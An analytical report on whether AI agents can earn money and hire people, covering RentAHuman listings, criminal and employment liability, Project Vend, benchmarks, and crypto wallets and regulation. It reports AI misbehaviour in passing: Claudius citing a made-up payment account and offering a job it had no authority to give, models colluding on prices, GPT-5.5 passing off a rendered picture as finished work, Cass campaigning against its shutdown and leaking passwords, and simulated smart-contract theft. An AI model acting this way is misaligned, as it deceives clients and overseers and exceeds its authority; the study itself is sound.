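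That result probably overstates how well the rules work. The paper's table of abuse classes contains only 35 cases, and if that count is right, the rules flagged at least 17 harmless listings. The researchers also wrote the rules after studying the listings, and they reclassified two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. A fair test would use listings the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules. They accept that a more careful poster could avoid detection, and they call the rules a minimum.

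Even so, the rules catch the crudest cases, and Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that RentAHuman was doing any similar screening. Listings that openly asked for batches of new accounts stayed up. Much of this would be misconduct on any marketplace, whoever posted it. Amazon Mechanical Turk already bans several of the same activities, and earlier research cited in the paper found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human clients. The definitions differ, but RentAHuman's share of 12 to 17 per cent does not suggest that opening a marketplace to agents made abuse unusually common.

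### How much work is there?

RentAHuman's sign-up figures rose very quickly. *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, by Wilkins, reports that Liteplo claimed more than 130 workers on launch day, and according to The Decoder he claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. In his profile in *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs the company, he claims 500,000 users and 20,000 dollars in monthly revenue after two weeks. JURIST later gave the platform's own count as more than 776,000.

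The sign-ups are mostly people offering to work. Gizchina compared 81,000 sign-ups with 82 active AI agents, or nearly a thousand people for each agent. An agent looking to hire would have plenty of choice, but sign-ups are weak evidence of how much hiring goes on. Some of the jobs were also tiny. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports one that paid a dollar to "subscribe to my human on Twitter".

The listings collected in February show a similar pattern. One listing can offer places for up to 500 people, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. Workers had filled 295 of them, or about 2.4 per cent. The home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties" that day, so the site seems to have counted every place as a separate job.

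At one point Mehta and Deshkumar describe the 295 as listings, which would mean that 97 per cent of the jobs had found at least one worker. That is inconsistent with their status table, in which 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Elsewhere they put the fill rate at 0.8 per cent. They also give two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953, either of which means at least 100 applications for every filled place.

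If each of the 295 places had paid the median of 25 dollars, the workers would have earned about 7,400 dollars in total. The true sum was probably much lower, because nine listings, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the filled places. Commission on these jobs could not bring in 20,000 dollars a month. The claimed revenue may have come from bookings outside the public listings, or from something other than commission.

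The Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for gigs on the platform and earned nothing. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Escrow did not protect the researcher, because the client got the follow before hiring anyone. The researchers suspect that this happens often, since 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" recorded no filled places. Some of those clients may instead have given up and closed their listings.

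The February data come from the platform's first two weeks, and demand may have grown since. Y Combinator lists current projects that include data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by an AI. These clients seem to be businesses that use agents, the ordinary case in which an agent acts in its operator's name.

### Who is guilty when contractors do not know the plan?

An AI system that hires strangers could split a crime into errands that each look lawful. When a human planner does this, English law treats the planner as having committed the crime if the person who carries out the physical act does not know what makes it criminal. The law calls that person an "innocent agent". Krook cites *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder.

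A contractor who unknowingly carries out one part of a crime is generally not guilty of it. But a contractor who knows the essential facts can be guilty of helping, and deliberately not asking may count as knowing. If a human planned the crime, that person is guilty. If an AI agent planned it, a court cannot convict the agent, because it is not a legal person and in law has no mind. The agent's user is guilty only if the user intended the crime or was otherwise at fault.

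Krook works through five scenarios, asking of four parties in each whether they would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user sets out to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
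| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of these 20 combinations, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Only eight of the answers are "No", so he presumably counts "very unlikely" as the ninth.

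The count overstates the gap because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which is more like a tool used in the crime than a suspect who went free. A victim cares whether anyone can be convicted, so the worst cases are in the first and third rows, when the contractors know nothing. In the first, Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make money and comes back to find it running a pyramid scheme staffed by hired people. In the third, somebody may well be guilty, but the police cannot find them and may be tempted to pursue the contractors, the only people they can identify.

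Krook proposes holding users and contractors liable without proof of fault (strict liability) where the risks are common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and would hold developers liable for large-scale harm. He rejects punishing the agent because anyone could start a new copy under another account. RentAHuman did not reply when a reporter asked about his paper, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

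Strict liability seems fairer for users than for contractors, because a user chooses to run an agent and can limit what it spends. A contractor sees only one errand, and the label he saw on RentAHuman in February almost always read "human". It would be hard to blame him for not taking special care with AI clients if the platform hasn't told him which clients are AI.

### Whose employee is the worker?

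Most jobs involve no crime, and the worker mainly wants to know who owes the money. An agent cannot owe it, so JURIST names three candidates for the other side of the contract: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The account owner seems the natural choice when there is one. If an agent registered itself and paid in cryptocurrency, a worker with a complaint might find nobody behind the account and be able to pursue only the platform.

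It can also be unclear whether the worker is an employee, with the rights and taxes that follow. Courts disagree even about Uber drivers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their fares and routes. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court had reversed its own position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app.

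The JURIST article argues that detailed instructions from a machine strengthen the case that the worker is an employee, because they leave little room for judgement. This seems right for someone who follows an agent's instructions all week, but less convincing for a single errand. David's Pepsi had to be cold and arrive at 19:30, but the person who brought it could buy it anywhere, take any route, and turn down the next job. Under the American tests described earlier, that person looks like a contractor, because the client controlled only the result.

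If a court found that someone hired by an agent was an employee, it would have to name an employer. In the Uber cases, the drivers brought their claims against the platform, a company with a bank account and a legal department. A marketplace that lets agents register with an email address may be the easiest party to sue.

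## How much money could an AI system earn or be given?

The median job on RentAHuman paid $25, so an AI agent could start hiring people with little money. The agents that have hired people so far mostly spent their operators' money. An agent without that backing would have to sell goods or services, attract gifts or investment, profit from trading, or steal.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Project Vend was a loss-making shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius's instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes in part, told it to make a profit from a starting balance and warned that it would be bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers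 on Slack.

Claudius could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge, so it was already buying human labour on a small scale. It could not choose its supplier, because its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling it.

Claudius quickly found sellers of unusual products but was poor at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers. It announced that it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke. Claudius bought many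 metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app. For a time, Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. Somebody at one of the two companies had presumably opened the real account.

The shop did better in a second phase, according to a December 2025 follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before placing an order. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

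Another change, giving Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Cash cut discounts by about 80 per cent and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". These exchanges would have added to the cost of running the models, and Anthropic does not say whether the shop's profits allow for that cost.

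The improvement was also partly due to the customers, since by the later months Anthropic's employees had grown tired of badgering Claudius for deals. Futurism reports that a version of the shop at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters were new to the experiment, started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Claudius also tried to hire someone. When an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. It replied that the appointment would have needed approval from the chief executive, Seymour Cash, anyway.

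Project Vend is good evidence that an AI agent can run a small shop at a profit when its customers are friendly and people do the physical work. It is weaker evidence that an agent could earn money independently, because even in the second phase Anthropic gave the agent, Claudius, no means of paying, so it had to check with a human before each purchase.

### A simulated year of vending

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model has a year to make money from a simulated vending-machine business. In the current version, suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

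The newest published result comes from a variant in which three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, which human shopkeepers could be prosecuted for, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

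Opus 5's balance is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but that estimate does not assume three machines sharing the same customers, so the comparison understates the model's performance. A bigger problem is that nobody in a simulation asks who owns the machine. Luna's shop, which must pay real rent, has not made a profit.

### Freelance work

An AI system can sell computer work more easily than physical goods, because nobody has to handle stock. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for pay, including logos, animations, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours.

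In each trial of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agree 94.4 per cent of the time.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six of them. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November with 41.3 per cent, which is about 99 projects. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21 per cent. The Center for AI Safety says that the score is doubling every three months. That rate can't last much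 longer, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety replaced its human judges with an AI system, the system passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, whereas the humans had passed 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the fake was discovered only when someone opened the model. An agent working for money could therefore earn more than its score suggests from clients who only glance at the work or leave the checking to another AI system, at least until clients complain.

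There are stronger reasons to think that it would earn less. The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, and it assigns the agent every job. A real freelancer has to open an account, find work and win it against other bidders, usually with the help of past reviews. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is probably higher than a new client's for a $200 logo, but repeat clients are likely to expect something closer to it.

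Prices are another difficulty. If an agent can make a poster for a few dollars, so can the client, who has access to the same models. This already seems to be happening on Upwork, whose managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the market as a whole. An agent with a new account and no reviews would be looking for this kind of work. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in the first quarter, but average income per contract fell by 13 per cent.

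### Starting a business from nothing

An agent could avoid the bidding by setting up its own business. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis tried this with Cass, an agent they built on the open-source program OpenClaw. They gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

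Cass designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. Fry's team then told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by nine the next morning. Cass sent out many messages and posts, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about the threatened shutdown, but it sold no mugs.

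A few hours is very little time to find a first customer, and many people also fail to sell mugs. But almost anyone can now open an online shop with little effort, as Cass did, so a shop is worth very little until somebody visits it. Claudius did not need to attract visitors because Anthropic's employees walked past its fridge every day.

Cass was also expensive to run and bad at keeping secrets. When the team asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but could not get past the website's bot checks, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage. Later Fry joined the team's group chat from another phone number, posing as George, an engineer the team had told Cass not to trust. George claimed that Cass would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything. Cass handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website, where a thief could have used them to take any money it had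 earned.

Claude Fable 5.2 produced a more promising plan in November 2026. The entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before local governments put them out to tender. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

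One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the plan plausible and says it would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. But the professor stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would give customers poor value for their money. Fable 5.2 estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. A model's estimate of its own prospects is weak evidence, and without customers this one can't be checked. The professor also suspected that a few hours of human work a week could fill the gaps. If so, a business like this is a realistic source of income for an agent with a helpful operator, but much less realistic for one without.

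### Gifts

In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X, after a public exchange with it about what it would do with money. This is the largest sum that anyone is known to have given an AI system because it asked. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, had built the chatbot from one of Meta's Llama models.

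The bot Truth Terminal had been posting about a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. In October 2024 an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency named after it, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and Truth Terminal promoted the token. Admirers sent tokens to the bot's wallet. Within weeks, all the GOAT in existence was worth more than a billion dollars at the market price, and the bot's share was worth more than a million. By the following spring, GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak value.

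Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallets, although reports at the time often described the bot as a millionaire. It could ask for money and post about tokens, but it could not move the bitcoin or the GOAT without him. He later planned for a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to hold its assets. In the terms used earlier, Truth Terminal was an agent acting through a fairly careful operator.

The million dollars also overstated what the bot's holding could have been sold for. A token's price reflects the last few trades, and if Ayrey had tried to sell the whole holding at once, the price would probably have fallen long before he finished. The $50,000 is a much better figure for planning because it was in bitcoin, which is easy to sell.

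Such gifts are unlikely to be common. Truth Terminal was a novelty, and Andreessen could afford to give it $50,000. The thousandth chatbot to ask for money would get much less attention. But an agent needs only one rich donor, and asking takes almost no effort.

Most of the money given to AI agents has come from the companies that run them. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, twice what Andreessen gave Truth Terminal, and Luna did not have to persuade the company. Outside investment is harder to get because investors usually want a share of the business, and an agent has no shares to sell unless somebody registers a company for it.

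### Trading and theft

Trading needs no customers or reviews, but an AI system would often be trading against software run by firms with better data. In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost money, with the worst losing more than half its stake. The contest was too short to reveal much about skill, because a lucky bet could win it, but it provides no evidence that an agent could support itself by trading. Newer models would also face competitors using newer models.

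In a smaller example from Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash endorsed the idea and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the price rose, and the engineer would pay the shop if it fell. At a dollar a pound, the shop would have lost $140, and it was charging nothing for taking that risk. Another colleague then mentioned that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts.

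In a simulated study that Anthropic published in December 2025, AI agents found ways to steal about $4.6 million from copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The figure is the value of the contents of contracts that human thieves had already robbed, and nobody lost money in the study. The agents showed a skill they could turn into income, whereas most of the evidence on selling shows agents struggling to find customers. But the owners of stolen money would want it back, and an agent that paid workers with it would leave a trail of payments for investigators to follow.

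### How many jobs would the money buy?

Of the four sources, selling has the strongest evidence. Project Vend had real customers over many months, and the Remote Labor Index measures work that people had paid for. The evidence on gifts is mostly one famous case, in which the money did arrive. None of this money reached an account that an agent had opened for itself. Humans supplied Claudius's payment system, Cass's card, Truth Terminal's wallets and the trading accounts in Nof1's contest. The Remote Labor Index and Vending-Bench involve no accounts.

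Someone, usually the operator, also has to pay for an agent's computing. Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Reading can still cost more in total, because an agent rereads its notes and history at every step. Suppose an errand takes 200 steps, and at each one the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000. It would read ten million tokens for $80 and write 200,000 for $8. Discounts for text the model has read before would lower the bill, but costs like these could explain how Cass spent $100 on paperclips.

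The Center for AI Safety's tests give a rough guide to what freelance work would cost an AI system. In July, the Center allowed each agent up to $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model. Because failed attempts also cost money, an agent that spent $150 on each attempt and succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time would have spent about $950 per accepted project, far more than the average project paid. With the same spending and November's success rate of 41.3 per cent, the figure would be about $363.

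Whether that leaves a profit depends on the price. The 240 projects had cost about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, but the median was $200 because a few large projects raise the average. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that an agent attempts 100 projects, clients accept and pay for 41 of them, and a platform takes a 10 per cent commission.

| Price per project | Computing per attempt | Takings after commission | Total computing | Left over | Jobs at $25 |
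|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50 | $7,380 | $5,000 | $2,380 | 95 |
| $200 | $150 | $7,380 | $15,000 | –$7,620 | None |
| $600 | $50 | $22,140 | $5,000 | $17,140 | 685 |
| $600 | $150 | $22,140 | $15,000 | $7,140 | 285 |

The last row is probably the fairest estimate for a model like Fable 5.2, though it may overstate the cost of computing, since $150 was a ceiling that not every project reaches. The $600 price assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This assumption has some support, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer.

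This estimate assumes that the agent gets 100 projects to attempt, which is doubtful. Computing is no obstacle, since many copies could work at once, but 100 clients would have to choose an unknown freelancer, and 59 of them would be disappointed. Their reviews would make the next 100 clients harder to find. The margin is also thin. If prices fell by 13 per cent, as the average income from Upwork's AI contracts did, the $7,140 would shrink to about $4,260, enough for 170 jobs.

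The other sources give figures of a similar size. Claude Opus 5's simulated $11,182 would pay for 447 jobs if it were real. Fable 5.2's information service, with a 20 to 40 per cent chance of making $20,000, would earn $4,000 to $8,000 on average, enough to pay for 160 to 320 jobs a year before computing costs. Andreessen's $50,000 would pay for 2,000 jobs.

Even that last figure assumes that hiring is free. An agent has to write the advert, read the applications, answer questions and check the result, and it must pay for the computing each step uses. If each hire cost $5 in computing, $50,000 would pay for about 1,670 jobs. If each hire cost $100 in computing, as Cass's paperclips did, it would pay for 400, and four-fifths of the money would go on computing.

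The money goes less far for permanent staff. The shop assistant in the earlier example costs $861.20 a week, including the employer's share of social security and Medicare taxes. Andreessen's grant would pay one such assistant for 58 weeks, leaving nothing for rent, stock or the agent.

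## Can an AI system hold cryptocurrency and pay workers in it?

None of the agents described so far opened the account that its money went into, but with cryptocurrency an agent could. A program can create a self-custody wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, in a fraction of a second and without applying to anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining the two technologies, points out that companies building wallets for agents often claim a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend on its own. If that were right, an agent could hire people without using a bank and perhaps without giving a name.

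### From a secret key to a payment

A wallet starts with a secret key, a very large random number. On Ethereum, one of the most widely used networks, software picks a number below roughly 10<sup>77</sup>. It then computes a public key from that number, using a calculation that is quick to do but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Finally, it shortens the public key to an address, which works like an account number. There are about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible addresses, so a thief who tried a trillion secret keys a second would need about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> years to find one that matched a particular address.

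To pay somebody, the software writes a short message ordering a transfer from one address to another. It then uses the secret key to compute a signature that is valid only for that message. The computers that run the network check the signature without seeing the secret key. They also check that the sending address holds enough coins, and then add the payment to a public ledger, after which the sender cannot take it back.

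Balances of a stablecoin such as USDC are entries in a smart contract, and a payment lowers one entry and raises another. USDC's issuer, Circle, controls the contract and can write conditions into it, including a list of addresses that may not pay or receive.

None of these steps involves a name, and software can compute a signature as well as a person can. But each transfer on Ethereum requires a fee in ether, the network's own coin, so an AI system whose wallet holds only USDC can't send it unless somebody else covers the fee.

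The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) uses the term "unhosted wallet" for a wallet that no service provider manages and whose user has exclusive control of the keys. The report also includes an example of how easily new wallets can be created. After a theft of nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025, North Korean hackers moved the money through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets.

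### Who controls the key?

Anyone who knows a wallet's private key can spend its coins, so control of the wallet depends on where the key is stored and who can access it.

The simplest place to keep the wallet's private key is a file on the operator's server. The agent can sign payments with the key, but the operator can read the same file and empty the wallet. The arrangement is risky for the operator too. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls it a poor fit for autonomous agents because whoever has the key has complete control. If one of the passwords that the agent Cass posted on a public website had been a wallet key, anyone who saw it could have taken the money, and there would have been no bank to ask for help. The paper recommends limiting the agent's powers instead, through measures such as a spending cap, a list of approved recipients and a sum above which a human has to agree. The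 wallet itself would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaved.

Another option is to split the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes systems in which several machines each hold a share and sign together without assembling the whole key. If the operator and the agent each held one of two shares, and signing required both, neither could spend alone.

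Stronger protection comes from a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's key there, out of reach of outside attackers and the machine's host. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered the program.

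An agent with its key in an enclave comes closest to having money of its own, but it still depends on other people. The host can switch off the machine, and if there is no copy of the key, the coins are then lost to everyone. Whoever wrote the program in the enclave decided what it would sign. The most capable AI models mostly run on their developers' servers, so an agent built on one would have to send queries out of the enclave and act on the responses, which the developer could stop providing.

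*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reaches a similar conclusion. A wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each step, which the survey calls automation, but it does not stop an administrator from shutting down the server. The survey adds that agents can already use ordinary financial services through software. Luna's company card is an example.

### Wallets made for agents

Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, offers a wallet that an agent operates with typed commands. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent signs in with a code sent by email and can then hold USDC, send it or trade it for other coins. There are spending limits for each session and each payment. Coinbase also covers the network fee on some payments, so the agent doesn't need ether for those. Before a transfer reaches the ledger, Coinbase checks it against US sanctions lists and blocks it if it finds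 a match.

Coinbase's feature table describes the product as a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", but further down the company promises that private keys stay in its own infrastructure. This is hardly self-custody by FATF's definition, which requires exclusive control of the keys. The agent never sees the key, and Coinbase can stop a payment. That is sensible protection against an agent that leaks its secrets, but it means the agent still depends on a company to make payments.

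Circle's *Agent Wallets* leave the user more clearly in charge. The user keeps custody, can set daily or monthly limits in USDC, and can list permitted and forbidden addresses. The agent spends within those limits and never sees any share of the key. This is the familiar arrangement in which an agent acts on its operator's account.

Coinbase also developed x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another over the web. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for this purpose decades ago. When an agent requests data, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, the agent repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server checks the payment and sends the data. The agent needs no account with the seller. A second version, released in December 2025, broadened support for older payment systems, according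 to Lourdesamy's *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments*.

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* claims more than 50 million transactions over the x402 protocol. That count is a poor guide to how much money agents spend, because x402 suits very small payments. At one cent each, 50 million payments would total $500,000.

x402 is of little direct use for paying contractors because it handles payments to web servers. An agent would instead use the wallet's ordinary command for sending coins. x402 could be more useful for earning income, because an agent can also use it to sell data or services to other agents for USDC.

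The internet company Cloudflare says in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) that agents lack both a way to pay and a stable identifier for signing up for services. A cryptocurrency address could partly serve as that identifier. If one address had paid 500 contractors on time, the next contractor might trust it without knowing who was behind it, much as people trust an online seller with good reviews.

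### Where names come back in

The usual way to get stablecoins is to buy them. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, a guide to the same product on Coinbase's Base network, gives a command for adding money that leads to Coinbase Onramp, where users buy coins with ordinary money. Exchanges in most large markets must run KYC checks on customers, as banks do, so the exchange will usually know who paid for the agent's coins. The worker goes through the same checks when she sells the coins for dollars.

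Between these two points, transfers are subject to the travel rule, which requires an exchange sending coins to another exchange to pass on details of the sender and the recipient. Under FATF's guidance, firms should also collect these details when one side of the transfer is a self-custody wallet, although there is then no second firm to confirm them.

In its July update, FATF (2026) reports that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions, or 83 per cent, have a law that imposes the rule, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Part of that rise is because fewer jurisdictions responded, and the number with such a law went up by only six. Of the 91, 55 had never taken supervisory or enforcement action over the rule, which leaves 36, a third of all respondents, with both a law and some record of applying it.

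The rule doesn't apply when one self-custody wallet pays another, because its duties fall on firms. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments, 58 rated it high. Only 31 jurisdictions collect market data on them, so at least 35 of the 66 gave a rating without such data. The high ratings may well be right, but nobody knows the volume of these payments. FATF tried to measure it but gave up on a definite figure because different companies' data disagreed too much.

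The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze funds even when no exchange is involved. It can add an address to a deny-list in the smart contract, and every transfer to or from that address then fails. The issuer does not need to know who holds the key, so it can freeze an anonymous agent's wallet as easily as anyone else's. Getting the wallet unfrozen may be harder, since somebody would have to come forward and explain where the money came from.

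Freezing has limits too. According to FATF, issuers mostly freeze funds after police ask them to or an address appears on a sanctions list. A new wallet paying small sums to contractors would probably not lead to either. Some coins, including bitcoin, have no issuer that could freeze them. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing.

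A stricter design is an allow-list, which lets only approved addresses use a coin. A financial institution in Switzerland plans a stablecoin of this kind. A bank or licensed crypto firm will have to identify the holder of each self-custody wallet before the wallet joins the list, so an agent could hold the coin only if an identified person or company was behind its wallet. Allow-lists are less common than deny-lists, and FATF accepts that they may drive away people who want privacy. If they became normal, they would do more to tie agents' wallets to people than any other measure here.

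### The rules in the United States and Europe

American law will soon put stablecoin issuers under closer supervision without requiring them to identify everyone who holds their coins. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. After that date, issuing a payment stablecoin will require federal or state authorisation, and from 18 July 2028 exchanges and similar firms may not deal in coins that break the rules, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

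The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule under the GENIUS Act on 21 October 2026. The rule covers matters such as reserves, custody and redemption (the issuer's exchange of coins for dollars). According to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*, it leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, and the Act requires issuers to be technically able to freeze or seize illicit coins.

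Two Treasury offices, FinCEN for financial crime and OFAC for sanctions, published their proposed rule for payment stablecoin issuers in the Federal Register (2026) in April. It was still a proposal on 5 November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The rule would take effect a year after the agencies finalize it, so it cannot apply before late 2027. Until then, the existing rules for money transmitters generally cover issuers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

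The most important proposal for an agent is one FinCEN and the banking agencies made in June, which would require stablecoin issuers to check the identity of the people and firms they deal with directly. The agencies considered requiring checks on all holders but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible, according to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026). If the final rule keeps that limit, an agent that receives USDC from somebody other than Circle will not have to identify itself to Circle.

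The European Union is stricter about transfers. Since 30 December 2024, its Regulation 2023/1113 has applied the sender-information rule to transfers of any size, whereas the American threshold has long been $3,000. When a customer moves more than 1,000 euros to or from a self-custody wallet, a European firm must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. But the regulation does not cover payments between two people with no firm involved. Only banks and electronic money institutions may issue a coin tied to a single currency in the EU, and both have duties to prevent money laundering.

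### Sending 25 dollars to a contractor

Suppose an agent hires a contractor to photograph a shop window for $25, the median pay on RentAHuman, and pays her in USDC. The agent's operator bought the coins at an exchange and sent them to a wallet the agent uses. The contractor receives the coins in a self-custody wallet, sends them to an account at a second exchange, sells them and withdraws the dollars to her bank.

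| Party | What it learns | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's exchange | The operator's name and bank account, and the address of the agent's wallet | The purchase or the withdrawal to the wallet |
| The agent's wallet provider, if there is one | An email address, and the amount and destination of each payment | The payment, before it reaches the ledger |
| Anyone reading the ledger | Both addresses, the amount and the time | Nothing |
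| The issuer of the coin | The same as any reader of the ledger | Transfers to or from either address |
| The contractor | The agent's address and whatever the agent tells her | The deal, by turning down the job |
| The contractor's exchange | Her name, her wallet's address and, from the ledger, the agent's address | The deposit, the sale or the withdrawal |
| The contractor's bank | Her name, and that $25 came from an exchange | The deposit |

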